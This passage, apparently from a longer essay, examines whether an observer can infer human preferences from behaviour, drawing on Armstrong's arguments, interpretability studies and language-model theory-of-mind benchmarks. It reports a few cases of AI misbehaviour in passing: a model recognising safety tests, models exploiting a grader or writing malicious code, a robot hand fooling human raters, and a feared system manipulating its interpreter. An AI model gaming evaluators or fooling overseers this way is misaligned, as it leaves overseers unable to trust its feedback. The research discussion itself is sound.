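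Suppose that Alice has good cards and Bob has been betting confidently, so that h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.1.

| Alice calls if P_win is | a | P_win | Move | What the code suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | Call | She wants to win and expects to |
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | Call | She wants to lose and expects to |
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | Fold | She wants to win but expects to lose if she calls |
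| Below 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | Fold | She wants to lose but expects to win if she calls |

The two programs that call do so for opposite reasons, and anyone who reads the code can tell them apart. Watching them play more hands would also reveal the difference. If Bob looked nervous and h₂ rose to 0.9, the program in the first row would still call, but the one in the second row would fold.

In a harder case, two programs make the same decision in every hand. One computes P_win and calls if it is above 0.5. The other computes Q = 1 − P_win and calls if Q is below 0.5. If Q stands for Alice's chance of losing, both programs want to win. If the programmer had named Q "chance of winning", the second program would seem to want to lose and to misjudge every hand. The computer would run the same steps under either name.

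Armstrong warns readers to be suspicious of his names for the variables. He has little doubt about h₁, because it rises as Alice's cards improve. But h₂ responds only to Bob's manner. If Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, she takes his confidence as a sign of a poor hand, so a low h₂ means that she expects to win. The program in the third row then folds in order to lose. Armstrong introduces h₂ as Alice's chance of winning, but a few paragraphs later describes it as rising with Bob's confidence, which would reverse its meaning.

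He suggests two kinds of evidence that would justify the original name. First, h₂ might show learning by falling for a certain kind of behaviour whenever Bob turns out to have had a good hand. Second, h₂ might respond to a wider set of inputs, for example by also rising when Alice's cards are better.

How a model changes with learning is not always a reliable guide to what it represents. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives a one-word clue and Alice has to guess which word on the table he means. He says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin", but her model of his associations puts "New York" closest, since New York is on the coast. If each round made this model worse, we might conclude that it is really a model of what Bob does not mean, and that Alice is trying to lose. Armstrong would still say that she is trying to win if the faulty model is part of a larger one that she uses whenever she sees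 Bob or thinks about him.

All of this evidence is about what Alice believes. A belief can be true or false, so an observer can compare h₂ with the cards that Bob eventually shows, but there is no such fact to compare with a preference. Even an observer who is certain that h₂ tracks Alice's chance of winning must still assume that she calls to get what she wants. She could instead want to lose, and call because of a fault in the last line of her program.

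### Three levels of access

In his post on learning human preferences, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge an observer might have about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy. *White-box* knowledge is knowledge of the mechanism that produces the policy, without labels for its parts. A commenter compared this to stepping through a program's source code after someone has replaced every name in it with a random string. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds the labels, so the observer knows which part holds the beliefs and which holds the preferences. People have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box knowledge about each other. When they see someone freeze on a stage, their theory of mind supplies the label "fear", even though they don't know the mechanism.

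Simplicity helps an observer infer a mechanism from behaviour. Many mechanisms produce the same behaviour, but the observer can discard most of them because they contain useless extra steps. Labelling the parts of a mechanism is a different problem, which Armstrong illustrates by drawing an agent as three connected boxes. Observations enter two boxes, and both feed a third, which selects an action. The sensible labels are "beliefs" and "preferences" for the first two and "action selector" for the third. He then draws the same agent with other labels and asks which of them an observer could rule out by requiring this pattern of connections.

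| Labelling | What it does to the diagram | Does it fit the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Beliefs and preferences feed the action selector | Yes |
| Swapped | "Beliefs" and "preferences" change places | Yes |
| Arbitrary | A box gets a name such as "Tuna" | No |
| Redrawn | New boundaries cut across the old boxes | No |
| Indifferent | Beliefs and preferences shrink to wires, and the action selector contains everything else | Yes |
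| Greedy or anti-greedy | Preferences contain almost everything, and the action selector is a small appendage | Yes |

The last two rows restate the degenerate accounts of the father. They are also the simplest, because they require no description of where one box ends and the next begins. If the mechanism has a thousand small parts, assigning each one separately to one of three boxes takes 1,000 × log₂ 3, or about 1,585 bits, while "put everything in the action selector" takes very few.

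Unlike the argument about behaviour, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, because the observer already has the mechanism. Adding labels doesn't let the observer predict anything more, so it only makes the description longer.

One commenter replied that specifying the boundaries may add very little to the length of the description. A program built from reusable parts is shorter than one full of copied code, so the simplest description of a mechanism may already be divided into modules. If the three boxes were already there, assigning the three labels would take only log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The commenter's example was a hockey match in which the teams change ends after the first period. A description that keeps the players' aims separate from their skills needs only one line changed when the teams switch.

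Armstrong answered that the modules that best shorten a description probably don't separate preferences from everything else. He added that a division that seems simple to people may not be simple to an observer without their theory of mind, though he conceded that it might be and called for experiments. The hockey example shows how an observer could find the part of a player that represents a goal, but not that the player wants the puck to go there, because a player who dreaded scoring and always steered the wrong way would need the same single change at the interval.

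### Adding constraints

Armstrong's remedy is to describe beliefs and preferences in so much detail that few labellings fit. He calls such concepts "thick". One such detail is that preferences usually change much more slowly than beliefs. One glance at the board can change what the father thinks about the position, but his hopes for Sunday afternoons with his daughter may stay the same for years.

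This rule excludes the swapped labelling, under which his preferences would change at every glance. It also excludes the greedy labelling, which counts everything he notices as part of his preferences, and the indifferent one if the part labelled "preferences" is a wire that carries each new observation. Nobody has to examine the thousand parts one at a time to apply the rule, which gives some hope that a few general constraints could replace many labelled examples. But other parts of the father change slowly too, including his handwriting and his knowledge of the rules of draughts. A theorist could also satisfy the rule by labelling a part that never changes as his preferences. And a fear of spiders can last as long as a love of chocolate, so the speed of change can't be used to tell wanting something from wanting to avoid it.

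More constraints would exclude some of these. Armstrong's examples are that sudden changes in preference usually accompany a personal crisis, that red faces and shouting indicate anger, and that particular behaviours show a bias. Any judgement that people can make about each other's preferences could be used as a constraint. He insists that somebody has to add these judgements explicitly, because observation reveals at most the unlabelled mechanism.

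### Whether a preference is a part

The diagrams assume that some part of the agent corresponds to its preferences. A commenter asked what would happen if there were no such part. Preferences might instead be a function that onlookers compute from many features of the mechanism, just as an average wage is not a part of any worker. One reply was that the labelled model would then be in the onlookers' heads. Another accepted that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot, but thought they might turn out to be a natural division of it once carefully defined. The first commenter also pointed out that anyone could write a version of the program that behaves the same but calculates a quantity called "preferences" and immediately deletes it, so finding a part with the right name proves nothing unless the part has some effect.

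Armstrong doesn't need one part to contain everything a person wants. He looks for proto-preferences, the small judgements in people's mental models, which he had earlier called model fragments. They can be as brief as "he's being silly" or "the second prize is actually better". *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists three ways to find them:

- reading the person's internal model directly
- looking for regret and surprise, which show that events did not match the model
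- trusting certain statements, such as what a sober, relaxed person confides to a computer

If the father is surprised when his daughter takes two of his men at draughts, he probably hadn't seen the jump. He can fake a groan, but a reliable signal of surprise in his brain would be strong evidence of what he believed, and most people would then infer what he wanted.

A value judgement found in the father's brain would be harder to interpret. If the judgement about his daughter were "good if she wins", it could be his own wish or just part of his model of what she wants. Checking whether it affects his moves wouldn't show which it is, because a father who wants to beat her also needs to know what she is trying to do. Someone must also decide whether reflexes express values. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong doesn't count reflexes themselves, but he does count people's attitudes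 to their own reflexes.

### Value signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have found brain activity they describe as a signal of value. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, offered monkeys a choice between two juices in varying amounts while recording from single neurons in a region just above the eyes. If a monkey was as likely to take three drops of one juice as one drop of the other, they inferred that the second was worth three times as much per drop. Some neurons' firing rates followed the value of one of the juices on offer. Others followed the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, regardless of where it appeared or where the monkey had to look to choose it.

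The researchers calculated the values in this experiment from the monkeys' choices, assuming that monkeys tend to choose what they value more, and then looked for neurons whose firing matched those values. Without that assumption, the experiment shows only that some neurons predict or reflect choices. The firing rate alone doesn't show what is good for the monkey either, since some neurons in this region fire less as value rises.

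Observers with different assumptions about what a preference is can identify it with different parts of the brain. Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) destroyed the nerve fibres that supply dopamine in the brains of rats. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but they still licked their lips at the taste of sugar, as healthy rats do. An observer who takes preference to mean pursuit will conclude that the rats lost their preference for sugar, while one who takes it to mean pleasure will conclude that it was unchanged.

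Researchers could still use such signals to interpret the father. They could calibrate a signal on choices that hardly anyone gets wrong, such as whether to take ten euros or twenty, and then record it while he plays. They would have to assume that the signal means the same thing during the game, but this is a much smaller assumption than a whole theory of mind. Armstrong hoped that brain scans could do for people what a printout does for a program, and was fairly sure that neuroscience could eventually confirm that people are sincere when they call anchoring a bias.

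### Testing labels by intervention

Artificial neural networks are much easier to study than brains, because researchers can read and change any number inside them and then run them again. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network uses. Its methods can immediately rule out the deleted "preferences" variable, since changing that variable would have no effect.

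Interventions can also correct a misleading label. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that makes a language model more likely to output the word "John", both when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off.

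Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, applied similar tests to more abstract concepts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. The researchers can then translate the activity at any moment into a short list of words. During some safety tests the list included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers removed the patterns of activity behind these words, the model sometimes showed new malicious tendencies.

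This is good evidence that the patterns affect behaviour and that their labels are roughly right. But the method labels a pattern by the word it makes the model more likely to produce, so it relies on the model's words meaning what ours do. An observer who was wrong about that, like the alien who misjudged when people are sincere, would attach the wrong labels but still see the same effects. The researchers also note that they can break down the same activity into words in many ways, and they choose among these by assuming that only a few words are active at once.

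Several explanations of the same network can pass even a complete set of interventions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough to check every possibility. The main test was to replace part of the network's internal state with the state it would have had for another input, and see whether the output changed as a proposed algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network.

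*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) contains a more general proof. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a mapping between the states of the two. If they allow mappings of any complexity, then under reasonable assumptions every network matches every algorithm. A sufficiently complicated mapping can itself perform the computation attributed to the network, just as the indifferent planner produces the father's moves whatever reward function it receives. Most researchers exclude such mappings by assuming that networks store information in a simple, linear form. This assumption narrows the possible interpretations of a network, as a normative assumption does for a person's behaviour.

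Recent work gives some support to the commenter who expected natural modules. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that individual neurons in language models are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. Their colleague Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can study a network's own parts directly, without first using a second model to untangle them. Their examples include a neuron for Colorado. A label like this is easier to check than "wants to win", because researchers can show the network texts about Colorado and see whether the neuron responds.

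The largest teams have become less interested in complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards safety work likely to produce benefits within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people catch less by reading their output. Another is that investigations of bad behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

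*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model puts a pattern of the model's internal activity into words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the pattern from those words. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers compared their findings with those of other methods. They also had automated investigators examine a model that had been badly trained on purpose, and the investigators did better with the tool than without it.

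Researchers can score an investigation like this because they know what the training was meant to produce. The Jacobian lens brought up "reward" and "bias" in one such model, which exploited flaws in the system grading it, and "secretly" and "trick" in another, which was disposed to write malicious code. Like the known rewards in Shah and colleagues' grids, these known aims let researchers check a method, but a method that works on them may not work on aims that nobody planted. Researchers can't plant an aim in a person. They could pay the father to lose to his daughter while they scanned his brain, but they would have to take his word that he was trying to lose.

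## Language models as a source of human theory of mind

Novels, court reports and advice columns are full of explanations of people's behaviour in terms of what they wanted, what they believed and where they went wrong. By learning to predict such text, a language model also learns which explanations people give in which circumstances. Armstrong came to think that these models can supply the assumptions his theorem requires.

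### Kasparov's opponents

His argument answers an objection from Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng. In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won a game against the computer Deep Blue. Russell thought it ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake. He therefore doubted that the theorem mattered much in practice.

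Armstrong agreed about Kasparov. But when he had tried to lose at chess to his own young daughter, he had sometimes failed because he couldn't get her to see the trick he had left open for her. He was fairly sure that Kasparov wouldn't play his strongest chess against a young daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars either. Onlookers can tell such games apart because they know what daughters and prize money mean to people. An AI doesn't automatically have that knowledge, since real and Monopoly dollars are both coloured pieces of paper.

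Armstrong then tried both cases on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In one prompt, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and moved his queen to a square that was not the best. In the other, he made the same move against his young daughter, whom he was trying to encourage to play. Armstrong asked each time whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did against Deep Blue, but that against his daughter he probably cared more about encouraging her.

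Armstrong concluded that the theorem is still true, but that language models have learned descriptions of the normative assumptions people use. Anyone can use these assumptions by giving a model a description of behaviour and asking it for a description of the goals.

The test with the daughter was easier than the draughts game because Armstrong had written in the prompt that Kasparov was trying to encourage her. He also described the move as poor in both prompts. He had therefore partly interpreted the scenes, and GPT-3 only had to complete the interpretation. A bare list of moves would have been a harder test. Still, nobody had given GPT-3 a rule about daughters or prize money.

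The theorem also covers everything people write, so GPT-3's answers don't refute it. GPT-3 predicts what people would attribute to Kasparov, but someone still has to decide to treat that prediction as a fact about him.

### What human feedback added

A commenter tried Armstrong's prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version OpenAI had trained further on human feedback gave the same sensible answers Armstrong reported. The original, or *base*, model produced a huge range of creative but unhelpful replies.

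We should expect this from a program that only continues text. A question about Kasparov's motives might come from a chess magazine, a comic novel or a school exercise, and each would continue differently. All of these continuations can be good predictions, and we have no special reason to treat any one of them as the model's judgement.

Counting the continuations doesn't help much. Suppose a base model completes the story of the draughts game a hundred times, and the father lets his daughter win in 70 of them. That 70 per cent is an estimate of how often a writer who had started such a story would finish it that way. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) notes that written text tends to leave out common events. A father who secretly lets his daughter win makes a better story than one who overlooks a jump, so the true share of fathers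 who let their daughters win may be well below 70 per cent.

Feedback changes this because people reward some answers and not others, but it may add little new knowledge about minds. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) cites evidence that the performance of base models correlates with the performance of versions trained to follow instructions, and infers that this training doesn't significantly alter a model's abilities. The inference is weak, since the correlation would also appear if training improved every model by a similar amount. Still, the inference fits the commenter's experience. The base model could probably already imitate a sensible observer, as well as many other kinds of writer, and the feedback made it imitate the sensible observer every time.

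The commenter also pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how it collected the feedback. OpenAI could have produced a different observer by collecting feedback from different people with different instructions.

Training on feedback can also make a model worse at predicting people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with versions that their makers had trained further, usually on human preferences. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds, such as whether to accept an offer or trust a seller. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In simpler settings, the result was reversed. The further-trained versions predicted better about four times as often as the base models in single-round games, and about twice as often for choices between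 lotteries.

Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that feedback teaches a model what people approve of. That predicts simple choices fairly well, but people who have been bargaining for several rounds also bluff and retaliate. A model that expects people to act more sensibly than they do may also mistake their errors for what they intended. But the study measured predictions, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake when asked about someone's goals.

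### Whether there is a theory behind the answers

One test for language models resembles the sweet box full of pencils. A bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn, and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. The model has to work out what Sam believes is in the bag. Kosinski (2024) needed stories that the models could not have memorised, so he had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new ones, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman (2023) then altered such stories slightly. When the bag was transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she would expect chocolate.

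Hu and colleagues think researchers draw opposite conclusions from such results because they ask different questions. Some want to know whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. A program that looks up every product in a table gives the right answers without multiplying. If its makers add an entry whenever it fails, its score will keep rising, but it still won't multiply. Hu and colleagues warn that companies may improve their models on published tests in the same way, and they call this "training away".

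A model can also be right for reasons unrelated to minds. It might predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes two popular benchmarks as prone to shortcuts, and reports that models trained on them quickly score above 90 per cent. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), training improved accuracy by similar amounts in small and larger models, but the small models stopped writing out reasoning that anyone could follow.

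Failures can also mislead. The story of the transparent bag tests knowledge of materials as well as knowledge of minds, and people too do worse on such altered stories than on the originals, though not as badly as the models did. The wording can affect the answer as well, because a reader told that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, which would normally go without saying, may suspect that she will rely on the label.

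Matching people's answers may be enough to learn what they want where they have already given plenty of answers. The computation behind those answers matters more in situations that nobody has written about. There is an argument that language models must do some of this computation. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) reports Andreas's (2022) view that language models form rough representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people in a text, and that these representations influence what the models write next.

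In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside two models for the computation that solves the task. Their prompts were stories in which someone looks away while an object moves, similar stories in which a photograph shows where the object used to be, and short pieces of code in which a saved copy of a list goes out of date. They swapped the output of one small component at a time between prompts and found components in the middle of the network that signal when a record no longer matches the world. Components closer to the output then fetch the answer.

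Much the same components did this for beliefs, photographs and code. The signal was also interchangeable to some extent. When Sahin and colleagues took the signal's direction from the photograph stories and added it to the belief stories, the answers shifted as strongly as they did with the direction taken from the belief stories.

So these models do more than recognise a familiar plot, but what they do isn't specific to minds. In people, one region of the brain responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have a mechanism only for beliefs. A mechanism that detects outdated records can explain how a model finds Sally's marble, but not how it would work out that Sally wants it.

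### Inferring desires

Evidence about desires is scarcer and less encouraging. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of mind should be a single account that works in any setting, both from mental states to actions and from actions to mental states. They tested whether a 2024 version of GPT-4o has such an account, using two kinds of story with the same logical structure.

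In one, Jason can take fruit from a nearby box or walk fifty steps to a basket. He has beliefs about which fruit each contains, and likes or dislikes apples and oranges. In the other, someone at a film festival can see a film in five minutes or another in ninety, with action and romance in place of the fruit. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would do were closer to a model of human reasoning than to any of the simpler models the researchers tried. But its answers about one kind of story were a poor guide to its answers about the other:

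| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two kinds of story |
|---|---|
| What the person will do | 0.48 |
| What the person believes | 0.78 |
| What the person wants | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and wants together | 0.39 |

Waiting an hour and a half is arguably a bigger sacrifice than taking a short walk, so even a person might not give the same answer in both cases. That could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain why the correlation is only 0.18 for desires when it reaches 0.78 for beliefs. GPT-4o's predictions of actions were also often inconsistent with its own inferences about the mental states behind them.

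A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a program could ask a model how someone with each possible goal would act, then reason backwards from what a person actually did. The program would not ask the model directly about goals, because writers describe what people do more often and more accurately than they explain why. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with explicit backward reasoning of this kind. With GPT-4o, its conclusions about agents' preferences had a correlation of 0.94 with the best possible inferences. When the researchers asked models directly, even with an instruction to reason step by step, the models' answers showed no significant correlation with those inferences.

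This large improvement shows that a model can have useful knowledge about behaviour that it doesn't apply when asked about goals. It also means that the designers supplied the rule for reasoning backwards.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

A similar gap appears between stating someone's belief and predicting what they will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check them. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. They asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each question. The current version of the study covers 21 models, including these:

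| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would give scores near 50 per cent, so it does not explain scores far below that. The models seem to judge Mary by what the reader knows rather than what she knows. Some may also have misread the last question as being about whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea, which would be a mistake about the question more than about Mary.

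An error of this kind would distort inferences about goals. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep his distance and call animal control. If the neighbour instead offered to carry the box, a program that reasoned backwards from this prediction might wrongly infer that he likes snakes.

A simple reminder closes part of the gap. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the person knew, it predicted behaviour correctly 96.9 per cent of the time, and its score on the judgements rose to 84.1 per cent. GPT-4o also improved but still got most of the judgements wrong.

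Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same with smaller models. A reminder raised one model's score on predicting behaviour from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent. Showing the model a solved example from a similar story improved its behaviour predictions about as much, but made its judgements worse. The model often has the relevant knowledge, but someone has to know which part of it the model needs.

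Other studies have tested whether models can act on what they know about beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models 600 tasks that required them to produce certain beliefs in simulated characters by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the human participants, though its success depended more than theirs on the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding. The characters believed whatever they saw and had no aims, so GPT-5 never had to work out what anybody wanted.

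The results were worse in *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), which tested how well 16 models that process both images and text could coordinate with partners through nonverbal signals. Instructing the models to reason about their partners' beliefs to a given depth did not reliably change how they behaved. Most of the models also failed to produce signals that pointed consistently in any direction.

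None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But both these tests and the gridworlds have right answers that somebody wrote into them. That limits what even better scores could show, because a model's answer about a real father can only be compared with other people's answers.

### Whose theory of mind it is

*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* notes that children explain behaviour differently from adults, and that explanations vary somewhat between cultures. A model trained on text from everywhere learns many of these explanations, in proportion to how much the people who hold them write. Training on feedback then favours the explanation that raters prefer.

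The result need not match any group of people. Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed person will look there, an error called the *curse of knowledge*. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave GPT-5 a test on which adults make this error. GPT-5 avoided it, giving a probability of nearly 100 per cent to the place where the uninformed person thought the object was. This answer is correct in the story, but it is not how people tend to answer. Oddly, though, GPT-5 scored only 40 per cent on judging people like Mary, where knowing about the mould seems to have misled it.

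A language model cannot safely use itself as a model of people, though a child perhaps can. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), people and five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either settled on a single solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. A model might still recognise people's goals well, since choosing goals and recognising them are different skills, but it would have to rely on what it has learned about people.

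### What the words refer to

Armstrong qualified his conclusion by noting that GPT-3 connects text about behaviour with text about goals. If we tell an AI to ensure human flourishing, its ability to write well about flourishing does us little good unless it means what we mean by "human" and "flourishing". Even people have no definition of these words that covers every future situation, so the AI would also have to extend them to new cases as we would.

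One reader thought this would hardly be a problem, because a model that learns the statistics of text also learns about the world. For example, sentences calling dogs mammals outnumber sentences calling them reptiles because dogs are mammals. Armstrong replied that a system with goals phrased in words would be under pressure to change what the words mean. It is much simpler to "ensure human flourishing" if "flourishing" can come to mean something easy to achieve.

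The reader answered that this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controlled the one interpreting it, and that a language model used only as an interpreter has no reason to distort anything. Armstrong thought that if the two were separate, the system pursuing the goal could manipulate or fool the interpreter.

Language models probably do learn what words ordinarily refer to, but Armstrong worries about what happens when another system is rewarded for producing descriptions that the interpreter will approve of. Something similar has already happened with human judges. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people rate its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked like a grasp and earned a good rating.

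### What the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré begin *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* with this robot hand. The raters approved because they believed the hand was holding the ball. An algorithm that accounted for this belief could credit their approval to grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it. The algorithm therefore needs a model of the raters' beliefs to interpret their feedback correctly.

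They describe each course of events x by a list of features. Let t(x) be the features that are really present, b(x) the features that the evaluator believes are present, and r the value she places on each feature. Multiplying each feature by its value and adding up the results gives

her score = b(x) · r

the score she would give if she saw everything = t(x) · r

The algorithm is given the first score and has to estimate the second. Suppose a program plays draughts with the girl, and the games are rated by the aunt, who cares about whether the girl wins and whether the program loses on purpose.

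| Game | What happened (girl won, game thrown) | What the aunt believed | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair win | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| Subtle gift | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| Obvious gift | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −2 |

An algorithm that is given only the scores for the fair win and the subtle gift, and assumes that the aunt notices everything, will infer that she doesn't mind thrown games. If it accounts for what she believed, it will infer nothing about thrown games from these two scores. Adding the score for the obvious gift shows that a win is worth 3 to her and a thrown game −5, so the subtle gift deserved −2.

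Lang and Forré give a general condition under which the ambiguity disappears. It is enough if the features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of features that the evaluator believed she saw:

t(x) = z₁ × b(x₁) + z₂ × b(x₂) + …

The true value of x is then the same weighted sum of the scores she gave to x₁, x₂ and the rest. If we know nothing in advance about her values, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The aunt can overlook many thrown games, as long as she sometimes spots one. If she never spotted one, we could not learn how much she minds from any number of ratings.

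All of this assumes the algorithm knows b. Suppose instead that the aunt wrongly thought the fair win was a gift, noticed the subtle gift, and missed the obvious one. Her scores then imply that a girl's win is worth −2 to her and a thrown game +5. These values are absurd for an aunt, but they fit all three scores exactly. So her beliefs cannot be inferred from her ratings, just as the father's mistakes cannot be inferred from his moves.

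Lang and Forré make a related point with a model whose only feature is "goodness". The model fits any feedback, but to write it down we would already need to know how good everything is.

They propose to get b from *foundation models*, large general-purpose models such as language models. Patterns of activity inside a capable model represent a great many features of whatever it is processing. One copy of the model, shown what really happened, would stand for t. A second copy, which should register only what the evaluator would notice, would stand for b. The algorithm would fit a simple formula to predict people's ratings from the second copy's activity, then apply that formula to the first copy's activity to score what really happened. Nobody would have to list the features that people care about, as long as weighted sums of the activity can recover them, and there is a good deal of evidence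 that they can.

It is hard to give the second copy the evaluator's blind spots. If the evaluator only lacks information, withholding the same information from the model is enough. If she lacks expertise, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable stage of its training. They call this the "most precarious assumption" of their untested proposal. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally, and a half-trained model may have different blind spots from a person's. GPT-5's freedom from the curse of knowledge also shows that a capable model doesn't automatically share people's errors.

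### Which answer to trust

Lang and Forré propose using a language model's theory of mind to interpret the people whose feedback might train another model. An algorithm built this way doesn't have to learn a theory of mind from scratch, and in that sense this stops the regress. But the designers still have to decide which of the language model's outputs to believe.

Language models offer many theories of mind to choose from. A base model and its feedback-trained version may give different accounts of the father. The same model may give one account of his goals when asked directly and another when a program infers them from the model's predictions. It may answer that Mary doesn't know about the mould and then blame her for buying the crisps. Asking the model which answer to trust only produces another answer, and observing the father's next game can't distinguish between accounts of his goals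 that predict the same moves.

Some answers also deserve less trust because of how the model learned to give them. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) hopes that a model could infer whether someone who asks for help with a tax return wants an adviser, a completed form or a lesson. But it might also mistake a complaint about a boss for a wish to resign. Street adds that training on feedback may reward answers that please people in the short term. If the father himself describes the game to such a model, it may give him the pleasing answer that he generously let his daughter win.

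The regress has therefore moved to the choice of output, where it is much smaller. Choosing one of eight candidate models takes three bits, while specifying a theory of mind from scratch would take far more. The three-bit figure is accurate only if one of the eight is nearly right, and the designers have to judge that with their own theory of mind. They can judge ordinary cases fairly well, and would notice a silly answer about Kasparov at once. But people have written much less about minds unlike their own and situations that have never occurred, and in those cases the designers may be unable to tell a silly answer from a good one.

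## General principles proposed to end the regress

Designers who take a theory of mind from a language model still have to judge its answers using their own theory of mind. They might avoid this if a general principle could identify the right account of a person without referring to details of human life, such as family or money. Such a principle might also work for minds unlike ours, which designers are poor at judging.

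A general principle that ends the regress would have to rule out the indifferent, greedy, anti-greedy and sign-flipped accounts of the father, and work for people who make systematic mistakes. We would also need a reason to trust it besides its results looking right to us.

### Competence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about how much behaviour can reveal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes crediting an agent with a goal if the agent achieves it far better than a random policy would and the goal is simple to describe. *PreDCA*, another writer's summary of one of her talks, gives the rule as a probability:

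P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well at U)

U is a utility function, which resembles a reward function but scores a whole course of events at once. U becomes twice as probable if half as many random policies would do as well. K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U, and each extra bit halves U's probability. This penalty is meant to exclude contrived goals. The summary gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at the goal of being exactly that table, but a complete description of the table would be enormously long.

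Kosoy's own text uses the same two ingredients to measure how goal-directed a policy π is:

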